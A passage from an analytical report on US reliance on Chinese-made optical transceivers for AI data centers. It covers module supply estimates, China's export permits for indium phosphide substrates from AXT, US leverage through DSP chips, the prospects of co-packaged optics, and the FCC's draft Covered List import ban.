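| Added by Starman and Gemtek, at most | 1 million |
| Non-Chinese supply at the end of 2027 | 21 million |
| US purchases at the end of 2027, if they grow 60% | 46 million |
| Remaining need for Chinese modules | 25 million |

In this case the Chinese share of US purchases would fall from 70% to about 54%, but US buyers would need more Chinese modules than they do now. This result depends heavily on growth in US demand. If demand did not grow, US buyers would still need about 8 million Chinese modules a year.

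Growth of 60% over the whole period is a cautious assumption, because Li reports that in March LightCounting forecast 60% growth in the world market for 2026 alone. If US purchases grew by 60% a year until the end of 2027, they would reach about 65 million modules a year, and the remaining need would be about 44 million.

US buyers could also outbid customers in other countries for modules from non-Chinese suppliers. If the 29 million modules the US buys each year are 60% of world purchases, the world total is about 48 million. Non-Chinese suppliers had at most 27% of world revenue at 800G and above in 2025, and the same share of 48 million modules would be about 13 million. US buyers already take 9 million of those, so outbidding others could gain them at most about 4 million more.

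Coherent, Lumentum and Fabrinet are missing from the table because public reports of their plans give buildings and dates but not module counts. With 60% growth, and with every available module from other countries, these three and the smaller makers would have to add about 21 million modules a year by the end of 2027, almost twice AOI's planned output.

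## The lasers, chips and indium phosphide that both countries depend on

Chinese suppliers lead in assembling modules, but they buy their most advanced chips from the US and Japan. Laser makers in those two countries buy some of their indium phosphide from China. The US or Chinese government could therefore disrupt module production that the other country relies on, but doing so would hurt its own companies.

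### The parts of one 1.6T module

A 1.6T silicon photonics module that Innolight assembles in Thailand for a US cloud company might begin in Beijing, where a subsidiary of the US company AXT makes indium phosphide substrates. Lumentum or Coherent would turn the substrates into CW lasers, Broadcom or Marvell would supply the DSP, and Innolight would ship the finished module to the US.

Counterpoint Research describes Broadcom and Marvell as a duopoly in fast DSPs, and names Lumentum, Coherent and Mitsubishi Electric as laser suppliers to Innolight and Eoptolink. MaxLinear, another US chip company, also sells DSPs, but its 1.6T production has slipped, according to Cignal AI.

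### Chinese lasers and DSPs

Chinese companies had 16.05% of the world's capacity for EMLs and CW lasers in 2025. TrendForce expects their expansion plans to raise this share to 27.58% by 2028. If world capacity doubled over those three years, Chinese capacity would have to grow about 3.4-fold to reach that share.

These shares are far below the 56% that Chinese suppliers hold in module manufacturing. Chinese laser makers could have met about 29% of Chinese module makers' needs in 2025 and could meet about half in 2028, assuming that laser and module capacity match worldwide and every module needs the same amount of laser capacity. The true figures are probably lower for modules of 800G and above, because the best EMLs still come mainly from outside China.

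Chinese laser makers are growing quickly, though. AXT's sales to them more than doubled from the previous quarter in both the first and second quarters of 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP* (2026). Higher prices probably account for part of the increase. One of these customers, Casela of Nanjing, has agreed to buy 173 million yuan ($25.4 million) of substrates in 2027. It will pay in full before the year begins in return for priority from AXT's subsidiary, according to a company filing on the data site Boardroom Alpha.

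Chinese companies show less sign of progress in DSPs. Neither Li nor Counterpoint names a Chinese alternative to the US suppliers. Chinese companies could make more of the modules that work without a DSP, but those modules rely on the chip in the switch or network card, which in US data centers often comes from Broadcom or Nvidia.

### AXT and China's export permits

AXT is based in Fremont, California, and listed on Nasdaq, but its plants are in China, where its subsidiary Beijing Tongmei makes the indium phosphide substrates. On 4 February 2025 the Chinese government began requiring export permits for indium phosphide, under rules that AXT's chief executive, Morris Young, describes as aimed at military uses.

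AXT must apply for a permit for every customer order. Young told investors in 2025 that the company typically hears back on a first application within 45 business days, and often sooner on repeat orders, Semiconductor Today reported. The first permits for indium phosphide took longer. They arrived in June 2025, four months after the rules took effect, and covered only some customers, according to *AXT Subsidiary Receives Export Permits for Indium Phosphide* (2025).

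AXT's sales have risen and fallen with the permits:

| Quarter | Indium phosphide revenue | Permits and customers |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.6 million | First permits arrived in June |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $13.1 million | New permits lifted total revenue well above AXT's forecast |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Not given | Fewer permits than expected; total revenue was $23 million, against a forecast of $27 million to $30 million |
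| First quarter of 2026 | $13.6 million | Slightly more permits than expected |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $30.7 million | China provided over half of AXT's total revenue |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $54.3 million | Demand exceeded supply, and AXT rationed all its customers |

Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q4/2025 revenue constrained by delay in China export permits* (2026) covers the fourth-quarter shortfall, and its *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3* covers the latest results. In August 2026, AXT had goods in stock for further orders but was still waiting for export permits to ship them.

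Much of the growth has come from inside China, where AXT needs no export permit. North America provided only 1% of AXT's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, down from 6% a year earlier. Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 17% in Q1 after greater-than-expected export permits* (2026) attributes the low figure to the permit restrictions. The rules give Chinese laser makers an advantage even when Beijing approves every application, because they can buy substrates without waiting for a permit or risking a refusal.

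### The agreements with Coherent and Lumentum

Coherent and Lumentum have both paid AXT in advance to reserve substrates. Coherent's chief executive also brought up the permits during a visit to China in May 2026, according to Wang.

Coherent's agreement runs for three years from June 2026 and covers 6-inch substrates, according to AXT's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of 2 July. Coherent prepaid $22.3 million, and AXT promised to expand production in Beijing through 2028. If AXT misses its commitment for more than six months in a row, Coherent can end the agreement and recover the unspent part of its prepayment.

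Lumentum's agreement is larger. According to AXT's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of 29 July, Lumentum pays a deposit of $43.5 million and will pay another $43.5 million later, on terms the companies will settle in 2028. AXT reserves a minimum quantity for Lumentum each year, and Lumentum owes money for any shortfall in its purchases. The reservation runs to the end of 2031, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT announces long-term InP supply agreement with Lumentum* (2026). If AXT fails to deliver and does not correct the failure, it must refund the unused deposit.

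These agreements give Coherent and Lumentum a place in AXT's queue, but they do not guarantee delivery if the Chinese government refuses an export permit. A refund would not replace the material a laser factory needs to keep running. Coherent's agreement also has a force majeure clause, which normally excuses a supplier for events outside its control, and a refused permit could well be one.

American money is also paying for more capacity in Beijing. AXT raised about $632 million by selling shares in April, partly to expand there. In October, institutional investors agreed to put another $285 million to $545 million directly into Tongmei, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT raises private equity financing of up to $545m in Tongmei*. AXT plans to double its indium phosphide capacity again in 2027.

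The US government is supporting the next step in the chain. In June the Department of Commerce (2026) signed a letter of intent to give Coherent up to $50 million to expand its indium phosphide plant in Sherman, Texas. The plant makes chips on 6-inch wafers, the same size as the substrates Coherent has reserved from Beijing. Unless Coherent can get enough substrates elsewhere, the expansion could increase its need for Chinese permits.

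### Japanese substrates, indium and rare earths

The other main substrate makers, Sumitomo Electric and JX Advanced Metals, are both Japanese. AXT believed it ranked first or second in the world, according to an August 2025 *Earnings call transcript*. Borecraft's *China’s InP export trickle leaves the AI optics bottleneck intact* ranks AXT second and describes the Japanese companies' output as largely committed to existing customers.

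Reliable current market shares for the three main makers are hard to find. If AXT is first or second among them, its share is probably between a quarter and a half, but this is a rough guess.

Japanese substrates still leave some dependence on China. Borecraft estimates that China refines about 70% of the world's indium, and the February 2025 controls cover indium as well as indium phosphide. AXT's Chinese joint venture JinMei now refines high-purity indium, so AXT has a secure source of the metal as long as it can export the result.

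Cignal AI thinks China's rare-earth controls could do even more damage by cutting off the supply of optical isolators. An isolator lets light leave the laser but blocks reflections, which would otherwise make the laser unstable. Most isolators contain a rare-earth garnet crystal that rotates the light's polarization in a magnetic field. An isolator costs little compared with a DSP, but a module designed to use one cannot ship without it. Cignal gives no figures for China's share of isolators or for existing stocks, so the threat is plausible but hard to measure.

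### How severe the shortage is

A widely repeated estimate puts 2026 demand for optical-grade indium phosphide at 2.6 million to 3 million wafers, against usable capacity of about 750,000. Li attributes these figures only to "industry data", without naming a research firm or giving the wafers' diameter. The diameter matters because a 6-inch wafer has nine times the area of a 2-inch one.

The capacity figure is plausible if it refers to 2-inch wafers. Borecraft gives the price of a 6-inch wafer as about $5,000, up from $1,400 before the controls. At the same price per unit of area, a 2-inch wafer would cost about $560, and AXT's third-quarter sales would equal about 98,000 of them, or 390,000 a year. AXT's share of 750,000 would then be about half, which is at the top of its likely range.

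The demand figure looks too high. A 2-inch wafer covers about 2,000 square millimeters. If each laser takes up half a square millimeter and only a quarter of them work, one wafer yields about 1,000 good lasers. Even with eight lasers in each of the roughly 80 million fast datacom modules likely to ship in 2026, the industry would need 640 million lasers, or 640,000 wafers. Telecom lasers and photodetectors also need wafers, but probably not another 2 million.

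The larger figure may include orders for later years, or duplicate orders placed with several suppliers to meet the same need. Buyers often order more than they need when they expect rationing. AXT's order backlog rose from over $100 million to more than $500 million in one quarter, partly because it now includes multiyear contracts. Some customers have also asked AXT to double or triple the quantities in their long-term agreements.

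Direct evidence from laser makers suggests that the shortage is much smaller than it would be if the industry had only a quarter of the material it needs. Demand exceeded Lumentum's laser capacity by roughly 30% in 2025, and Lumentum gave priority to its most important customers, according to TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026). At AOI, orders exceeded supply by 20% to 40% in August 2026. A shortage of this size delays many orders and raises prices.

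The shortage has made substrates much more profitable. AXT's gross margin, excluding certain accounting items, rose from 22.4% in the third quarter of 2025 to 56.1% a year later, helped by higher prices and larger wafers. That is higher than Innolight's 45.8% in the first half of 2026.

### What each government could cut off

Chinese retaliation is a real possibility. AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026) reports that the US administration plans to go ahead with import limits on Chinese data center equipment. The table compares the main ways either government could restrict parts. The timings are rough estimates based on the number of production steps between each part and a finished module.

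| Action | First companies to run short | When fewer modules would ship | Cost to the country that acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| China refuses permits for indium phosphide | Lumentum, Coherent and other foreign laser makers | After several months | Chinese module makers get fewer foreign lasers |
| China stops exports of isolators or their materials | Module and laser makers outside China | Within weeks or months, depending on stocks | Chinese suppliers' plants in Southeast Asia may also run short |
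| The US bars sales of DSPs to Chinese suppliers | Innolight and Eoptolink | Within weeks or months, depending on stocks | US data centers lose most of their fast modules; Broadcom and Marvell lose major customers |
| The US bars sales of lasers to Chinese suppliers | Innolight and Eoptolink | Within weeks or months, depending on stocks | The same loss of modules, unless Japanese and Chinese lasers fill the gap |

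An interruption in the supply of indium phosphide would take longest to have an effect, because a laser maker must process the substrate, test the chips and deliver them before a module maker can use them. The closest precedent is the four months without permits in 2025. AXT's indium phosphide revenue fell to $3.6 million in the second quarter, but worldwide revenue from datacom optics still doubled between early 2025 and early 2026. Laser makers probably drew on stocks and Japanese substrates. That would be harder now because AXT is rationing its customers and most Japanese output is committed.

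The size of the loss depends on AXT's share of the market. Suppose AXT makes 25% to 50% of the world's substrates and exports half of them, while the Japanese makers supply the rest and sell only outside China. If China stopped issuing export permits, foreign laser makers would lose between a seventh and a third of their substrates. Restrictions on indium could increase the loss by affecting the Japanese makers too.

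Some of the harm would fall on China. Foreign companies had about 84% of EML and CW laser capacity in 2025, and Innolight and Eoptolink buy from them. With fewer lasers to sell, Lumentum and Coherent might supply their own module businesses and other US customers first. Chinese laser makers could make up part of the shortfall because they would have more of AXT's substrates, but they could not quickly replace the fastest EMLs.

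### How much leverage the US has

Cignal AI argues that the US has limited leverage and could not respond if China withheld key components, yet it also calls the situation "mutually assured destruction". The DSP supply supports the second description. Innolight could not build most of its 1.6T modules without DSPs from Broadcom and Marvell, and it has little business in mainland China to fall back on.

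Cignal's argument that using this power would hurt the US is more convincing. Chinese suppliers provide roughly 70% of the fast modules that US buyers need. Cutting off their DSPs would stop production of 800G and 1.6T modules that US data centers have already ordered, and would do harm sooner than an import ban limited to new models. The threat is therefore hard to believe while US companies depend so heavily on these modules.

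China has a similar problem, but it can act more precisely. Its Ministry of Commerce already decides on each export order separately, so it could delay shipments to one US laser maker while approving another's, without announcing a new policy. China would also lose little money on the substrates themselves, because AXT's export sales are small. AXT's worldwide indium phosphide revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was less than 1% of the $7.7 billion in global spending on datacom optical components in the first quarter. China could also end the delays before the shortage reached Innolight.

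The US could also let Broadcom and Marvell sell DSPs for modules bound for US data centers while blocking sales for modules bound for Chinese ones. Chinese cloud companies mostly use slower modules, so they might find substitutes more easily, and US officials would have to track where each module went. Still, this option would harm US data centers much less than a complete cutoff, and Cignal does not consider it.

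Each country holds back partly because it needs the trade to continue, so a strict US ban on importing Chinese modules would make further restrictions by both more likely. If US companies could no longer buy those modules, cutting off China's supply of DSPs would do much less harm to US data centers and could free chips for AOI and other manufacturers that are short of them. China would also have less to lose by withholding indium phosphide, because Innolight would already have lost its US sales.

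Reducing the risk from indium phosphide would cost the US and Japan much less than replacing Chinese module factories. AXT originally planned to spend $14 million on expansion in 2026 and $100 million in 2027, while AOI invested $565.5 million in a single quarter. But AXT is expanding plants that already have trained workers and proven furnaces. A new producer would need to learn to grow large crystals with few defects, find indium outside China and win approval from laser makers, which would probably take years.

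## Whether co-packaged optics would reduce the dependence

Co-packaged optics (CPO) could eventually replace about half the plug-in modules in a US AI cluster with parts mainly from Taiwanese companies, but it probably won't reduce the dependence much before 2029. CPO doesn't replace the modules at the GPUs, and a Chinese company helps build the lasers for Nvidia's newest switches.

### How a co-packaged switch works

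In an ordinary switch, an electrical signal travels tens of centimeters from the switch chip to a module in the front panel. According to Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*, a 200-gigabit lane can lose up to 22 decibels, which leaves about 0.6% of the signal's power. Co-packaged optics converts the signal to light beside the switch chip, inside the same package. The loss falls to about 4 decibels, so about 40% of the power arrives, and the signal no longer needs a digital signal processor (DSP) to repair it.

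An optical engine does the conversion. It stacks an electronic chip on a silicon photonics chip and contains most of a plug-in module's components, but not the DSP or the lasers.

The light starts in a separate laser module, which plugs into the front panel, away from the heat of the switch chip. A fiber carries it to the engine, where the silicon chip divides it among several lanes. The switch chip sends each lane's data to the engine as a changing voltage, which controls how much light a tiny silicon ring beside the light's path lets past. The light then leaves through another fiber to a connector on the front panel. Incoming light reaches the engine through its own fiber, and a photodetector turns it back into an electrical signal.

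The rings are hard to make and control. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026) calculate in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, a SemiAnalysis study, that a 2°C temperature change can spoil a ring's modulation, so the rings need heaters to keep their temperature steady. Nvidia credits its work with the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC for making the rings reliable in volume production.

### How much power it saves

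A 1.6T plug-in module uses about 30 watts, more than half of it in the DSP, according to Nvidia's *A New Era in Data Center Networking*. Published comparisons with co-packaged optics differ somewhat:

| Source | Plug-in module | Co-packaged optics | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, earlier figures | 30 W | 9 W | One interface |
| Nvidia, Spectrum-X | 25 W | 5 W | One port |
| Patel and colleagues, Quantum-X | 16–17 W | 4–5 W | 800G |
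| Meta, for a Broadcom switch | 15 W | 5.4 W | 800G |

Nvidia now advertises a fivefold improvement. The figures from Meta and SemiAnalysis suggest that three- to fourfold is more realistic.

According to *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us*, by the AI cloud company Lambda, a whole co-packaged Quantum-X switch uses 3.95 kilowatts, compared with 7.0 for a standard one. Saving 12 watts on each of the switch's 144 ports accounts for about 1.7 kilowatts of the difference. The other 1.3 or so must come from elsewhere, perhaps from cooling and from simpler output circuits on the switch chip.

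These savings are small for a whole cluster, because GPUs use most of the power. Patel and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs needs 435 megawatts, of which transceivers use 17. Co-packaged switches would cut total power by 2% and total cost by 3% in a three-layer network. If the switches' extra ports let the builder remove a layer, the savings would be 4% of power and 7% of cost.

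The buyer may not save anything on the optics themselves. The engines and lasers for one Quantum-X switch cost about $35,000 to $40,000 to make, while the equivalent plug-in modules cost $72,000. But if Nvidia adds a 60% gross margin, the buyer pays $80,000 to $90,000 for the engines and lasers, so most of the financial benefit could go to Nvidia.

### Who makes Nvidia's switches

Nvidia sells two families of co-packaged switches. Quantum-X uses InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, and Spectrum-X uses Ethernet. The Quantum-X model has 144 ports of 800G and replaces 72 plug-in modules of 1.6T. The smaller Spectrum-X model has 128 ports of the same speed and replaces 64 modules. The larger one has 512 ports, so it would replace 256 modules.

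StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production* names the manufacturer at each stage:

| Stage | Company | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon photonics chips | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Packaging and testing | SPIL | Taiwan |
| Laser chips | Lumentum | US |
| Laser module subassemblies | TFC Communication | China |
| Final switch assembly | Foxconn | Taiwan |

Nvidia tests the finished switches itself, according to Zhang Yaqi, in *英伟达CPO交换机全面量产，AI数据中心迈入“硅光时代”！*, an article for Wallstreetcn.

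Nvidia's longer list of partners for the two families together includes Coherent and Japan's Sumitomo for the laser modules and Fabrinet for switch assembly. TFC is on this list too, as a supplier of fiber connections along with Corning, Senko and others. Innolight and Eoptolink are on neither list.

### What had shipped by late 2026

The first large installation of co-packaged optics is in Canada. On 16 November 2026, Lambda announced that it had connected more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in Quebec with Quantum-X switches, according to Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches*. Lambda's planning table lists 216 switches for a cluster of 10,368 GPUs, enough to replace about 15,600 modules, or about 0.02% of the roughly 80 million fast datacom modules likely to ship worldwide in 2026.

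Nvidia announced full production of its Spectrum-X co-packaged switch on 14 August, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达官宣CPO交换机全面量产！硅光新时代来了？* (2026). The switches were shipping to select partners, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA and Broadcom Begin Volume Ramp of CPO Switches*. Broadcom was also shipping limited numbers of its own co-packaged switch, which Meta has tested.

Nvidia names CoreWeave, Lambda, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as the first adopters of Spectrum-X, and StorageReview adds IBM Cloud and Nebius. Neither source gives quantities, so a listed company may have bought a handful of switches or thousands. Neither list includes Amazon or Google, which gets nearly 80% of the fast modules for its TPUs from Innolight and Eoptolink.

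### How many modules would remain

A co-packaged switch eliminates plug-in modules only at its own end of each link. In Nvidia's Quantum-X demonstration, the switch connects to GPU racks that still use plug-in modules.

A three-layer network for 100,000 GPUs needs about 350,000 modules if each switch module serves two ports. Co-packaged switches would eliminate the 250,000 modules on the switch side and leave the 100,000 at the GPUs. Storage, management and outside connections would also still need modules, about 0.7 to 2.2 per GPU in Nvidia's designs. With those included, co-packaged switches would eliminate roughly 45% to 60% of the cluster's modules.

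Lambda gives a larger figure of about 655,000 switch modules for a data center with 128,000 GPUs, and says CPO removes this kind of component entirely. The count fits a three-layer network with a separate module for every switch port. Two-port modules would halve it. Even with CPO in the switches, about 128,000 modules would remain at the GPUs.

The 512-port Spectrum-X switch could also remove a layer of switches from the network. With *k* ports per switch, a two-layer non-blocking network can connect *k*²/2 GPUs, or 131,072 when *k* is 512. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would then need fewer switches and fibers but still need 100,000 modules at the GPUs.

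### Repair and reliability

A technician can replace a failed plug-in module in minutes, but if an optical engine fails inside a co-packaged switch, the whole switch may have to come out. Nvidia therefore puts the lasers, which fail most often, in removable modules on the front panel.

That solves only part of the problem, because each laser module in a Quantum-X switch feeds eight ports. Removing one interrupts eight links, whereas removing a two-port plug-in module interrupts two. Quantum-X holds its optical engines in sockets, in groups of three, but Nvidia solders the Spectrum-X engines in place, so a failed Spectrum-X engine would probably be harder to replace.

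The best public reliability data come from Meta, which ran 15 of Broadcom's co-packaged switches for about 11 months. Patel and colleagues report an average of 2.6 million hours between failures for each 400G port, compared with 0.5 million to 1 million for plug-in modules. In a network with 500,000 800G switch ports, equivalent to a million 400G ports, a failure would occur about every two and a half hours instead of every 30 to 60 minutes.

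Meta's test covered 15 million port-hours. If the average comes from all of those hours, it is based on only about six failures. With so few failures, the true average could be anywhere from about 1.1 million to 7 million hours, though even the low end is slightly better than the average for plug-in modules. The improvement is also smaller than the 10- to 15-fold gains Nvidia advertises for its switches, which use a different design.

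Patel and colleagues want much larger tests outside the laboratory, where dust and changing temperatures could cause new faults. They also note that failures a technician cannot repair on site were rare, at a rate of 0.06%, but each would disable 64 ports of 800G at once. Lambda's cluster should eventually provide the field data they want. So far Lambda has reported steadier signals, equal throughput and cooler optics (a median of 36°C instead of 51°C), but no failure counts.

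Some buyers also worry about price. A company that buys plug-in modules can make several suppliers compete, but with co-packaged optics it has to buy the optics from the switch maker. For US companies, the change could replace dependence on Innolight with greater dependence on Nvidia. Nvidia still sells switches that use plug-in modules, so for now buyers can choose not to use co-packaged optics.

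### Other ways to use fewer modules

Engineers have several alternatives to CPO, and some of them would leave Chinese suppliers' share unchanged:

| Design | Plug-in modules it removes | Who supplies the optics |
|---|---|---|
| Co-packaged optics | Those in switches | TSMC and its partners; module makers still supply the GPU end |
| Near-packaged optics | Those in switches | Engine makers, which could include today's module makers |
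| Modules without a DSP | None | Today's module makers |
| Active copper cables | Those on links of a few meters | Nobody, since the link has no optics |
| Google's optical circuit switches | Those in the switches between racks | Today's module makers, for the TPU racks |

#### Near-packaged optics

Near-packaged optics (NPO) puts the engine on a separate base close to the switch chip, usually in a socket. The signal travels farther than in CPO, so NPO saves less power, but a technician can remove a failed engine. A switch maker could also buy engines from several suppliers, which gives module makers a better chance to keep the business.

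It is unclear how widely companies will adopt co-packaged optics (CPO). *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) describes near-packaged optics (NPO) and CPO as rivals for the fastest links, while IDTechEx's *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) 2026-2036* reports that many in the industry expect to go straight to CPO. The US company Lightmatter plans to sell near-packaged engines in 2026 or 2027 because it expects large cloud companies to want to try them before committing to CPO.

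There is little public evidence of how far Chinese companies have got in developing these engines. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Boom Sparks New Wave of Optical Communication Upgrades* (2026), a report from a September trade fair in Shenzhen, mentions near-packaged optics (NPO) as a new area of competition but names no products. Innolight and Eoptolink have the assembly skills to make the engines, so US buyers who switch to NPO could easily end up with the same suppliers.

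#### Modules without a DSP

Patel and colleagues estimate that using linear pluggable optics, which have no DSP, throughout the network between GPUs would cut transceiver power by 36%, but buyers have been slow to adopt them.

This design would not reduce dependence on Chinese module makers. It could weaken US leverage over them, because they would need fewer DSPs from Broadcom and Marvell.

#### Active copper cables

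Active copper cables, which have a signal-restoring chip at each end, could replace the modules between the GPUs and the first switches. Unlike CPO, the cables would remove the modules at the GPUs, but 200,000 of the 350,000 modules in the 100,000-GPU example would remain at the switches.

Nvidia now often puts the first switches at the end of a row of racks, which is too far from the GPUs for many of these cables.

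Patel and colleagues also describe co-packaged copper, in which cables plug directly into the chip's package. It is most useful inside a rack, where the links are already copper, so it would mainly postpone the move to optics there.

#### Google's optical circuit switches

Google's optical circuit switches use mirrors to redirect light without converting it to an electrical signal, so a link through one needs only the two modules at its ends, rather than the four needed with an ordinary switch.

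The mirrors in an optical circuit switch cannot read the address on each packet, so software must set up the paths in advance. That suits Google's TPU clusters, where traffic follows a regular pattern, but optical circuit switches cannot replace every ordinary switch.

Google's design needs fewer modules per chip than Nvidia's networks, but its TPU clusters probably depend more on Chinese suppliers than the average US cluster. Using fewer modules would reduce the size of a shortage, but it doesn't change who manufactures the modules. That could change if Google makes more of its own optical parts, which TrendForce reports it is trying to do.

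### Whether supply would move away from China

Chinese companies lose the most to co-packaged optics (CPO) in assembly, which is what they do best. Cignal AI's *CPO and ELSFP 1Q26 Update* (2026) describes Innolight and Eoptolink as assemblers with little to offer in a closed system such as Nvidia's, and forecasts that packaging experts such as TSMC will gain the most. Both Chinese companies are therefore promoting denser plug-in modules, as well as open versions of CPO that they could contribute to.

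At the pace of early 2026, US buyers took about 29 million fast modules a year, around 20 million of them from Chinese suppliers. If every US cluster used co-packaged switches, buyers would need 45% to 60% fewer modules in total, leaving demand of 12 million to 16 million a year. Non-Chinese suppliers already provide about 9 million, so the need for Chinese modules could fall to between 3 million and 7 million.

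Nvidia and its competitors would have to produce about 180,000 to 240,000 switches the size of a Quantum-X to replace 13 million to 17 million modules a year. That is around 1,000 times as many switches as Lambda needed in Quebec.

TSMC's packaging capacity is one obstacle. TrendForce notes that co-packaged switches compete with AI chips for packaging lines, so making more switches could mean making fewer GPUs. Other manufacturers are starting to enter the field. Electronics360 reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC delivered silicon photonics chips from its Singapore factory in July 2026 and that Samsung plans mass production in 2028. PIC Magazine's *Taiwan’s CPO supply chain expands* describes a growing number of Taiwanese companies in packaging, connectors and testing. Much of the supply would still be in Taiwan, so a crisis there could cut off both GPUs and the optics that connect them.

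Chinese companies would keep part of the work. TFC supplies laser modules for Spectrum-X switches, which have no light without them. US buyers could replace TFC more easily than Innolight, though, because Coherent, Lumentum and Sumitomo can also assemble these modules. Lumentum has already received its largest order ever for them. TrendForce says US restrictions could extend to co-packaged and near-packaged engines.

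CPO also still needs indium phosphide lasers. Nvidia advertises a fourfold reduction in their number, but that is relative to plug-in modules with one laser per lane. Most 1.6T modules now use silicon photonics, with four lasers for eight lanes. Seventy-two of those modules contain 288 lasers, while a Quantum-X switch has 144, so the reduction compared with them is about twofold. Each remaining laser must be stronger because it lights more lanes, so the reduction in material is probably smaller still.

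Inside the rack, CPO would increase demand for lasers because it would replace copper links, which use none. Nvidia's Rubin generation gives each GPU 14.4 terabits per second of in-rack bandwidth, or 72 lanes at 200 gigabits per second. With one laser for every four lanes, each GPU would need 18 lasers at its end and 18 at the switch. The plug-in modules between racks now need about 12 per GPU. A large shift to optics inside racks could therefore worsen the shortage of indium phosphide and make Chinese export permits matter more.

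### Adoption forecasts

Forecasters mostly expect CPO to start between racks, where optics are already standard, and to grow fastest inside racks later:

| Source | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | January 2026 | Limited early use between racks; large cloud companies plan to use it inside racks by the end of the decade |
| Cignal AI | April 2026 | Few ports in 2026, growth from 2027, and over 25 million ports a year by 2030 |
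| Li | August 2026 | Plug-in modules remain the main choice for several years |
| TrendForce | 2026 | Volume production expands in 2027 and 2028 |

Cignal's forecast is the most useful for judging dependence because it counts ports. If each port replaced one module, 25 million ports would replace less than a third of the modules likely to ship in 2026. The actual share would be lower, because many of the ports would be inside racks and some plug-in modules serve two ports. The total market will also be larger by 2030. Cignal expects CPO to have little effect on sales of plug-in modules at first.

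TechInsights' *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO)* is more optimistic about revenue, projecting nearly $29.9 billion for CPO by 2030, though it still expects plug-in modules to dominate. That would be about $1,200 per port across Cignal's 25 million ports. The optics in a Quantum-X switch cost the buyer roughly $600 per port with a 60% margin, so TechInsights probably expects more ports or counts more of the equipment. For comparison, Lightwave's *AI scale-up raises the stakes for transceivers and CPO adoption* cites LightCounting's estimate of $26 billion for all Ethernet transceivers and CPO in AI clusters in 2026.

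LightCounting thinks adoption of co-packaged optics inside racks could exceed its forecasts between 2028 and 2031. Amazon has a financial reason to adopt the technology, because in December 2025 Marvell gave it the right to buy Marvell shares at a fixed price. The terms depend on how much Amazon buys of the optical technology from Celestial AI, a startup Marvell was then acquiring. Patel and colleagues expect Amazon to use this technology in its Trainium 4 chips, and Marvell expects sales of it to reach an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of 2028.

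Growth of this kind would do more to keep Chinese module makers out of a new market than to take away their existing one. Amazon's GPUs and Trainium chips would still need a network between racks, which would probably still use mostly plug-in modules.

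## The FCC's draft import ban and the dispute over it

The US has not banned Chinese optical transceivers, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has not formally proposed a ban. On 4 August 2026 Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on new models and that officials hoped to publish it before the end of the year. By 11 November the FCC had not addressed the subject publicly, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. It appears to have announced nothing since.

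The plan may have since narrowed. Two people told Reuters that officials were considering a ban that would start at the 3.2T generation, which will not reach volume production until 2028. The investment bank Morgan Stanley had described the same threshold in a note to clients in October.

Martindale's headline of 11 August, "FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers", was therefore wrong. An FCC proposal is a published document that invites public comment. The FCC did publish one on 7 August, which may have added to the confusion, but it concerns the rules for all equipment on the FCC's security list and does not add transceivers to that list. The FCC may never propose a transceiver ban, since it has banned other products without a proposal.

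### How a Covered List ban works

Lawyers expect any ban to use the Covered List, the FCC's list of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Arnold & Porter's *The FCC’s Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026) explains that the FCC cannot add to this list on its own initiative. Congress, the Commerce Department or a body with national security expertise must first determine that the equipment poses such a risk.

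The FCC acts quickly once it has that finding. On 27 July 2026, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent it findings on foreign-made power inverters and robots. The next day, the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) added both to the list.

Equipment on the FCC's Covered List cannot get a new FCC authorization. Most electronic devices need one before a company can import or sell them, because digital circuits give off radio waves even unintentionally. The FCC therefore has power over far more than phones and radios. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman et al., 2026) adds that the list works quickly, allows exemptions and is hard to challenge in court. The FCC has argued that a company must ask the full Commission to review a listing before suing.

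#### Models already on the market

A company can keep importing models that the FCC authorized before the listing. But any new model or variant needs a new authorization, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). This seriously limits transceiver makers, who revise their products often. Cignal AI expects many revisions of 1.6T modules and another round of cheaper 800G modules, and thinks both would count as new. If a shortage forced Innolight to switch DSP suppliers, the revised module might also need a new authorization.

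The FCC has allowed some changes of this kind. After it listed foreign-made consumer routers in March 2026, it let existing models keep receiving software updates. It later let some companies change hardware parts for a year because of shortages. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) describes these waivers. Transceiver makers would probably request similar ones.

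The FCC can also stop imports of the old models later. In June 2026 it did so for equipment put on the list in 2024 or earlier. *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, describes this as closing a loophole. Huawei's equipment had been on the list for five years by then, but drones may get much less time. The FCC listed foreign-made drones in December 2025 and asked for comments on stopping imports of some older models seven months later. In both cases, owners could keep using what they had already bought.

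#### Conditional approvals

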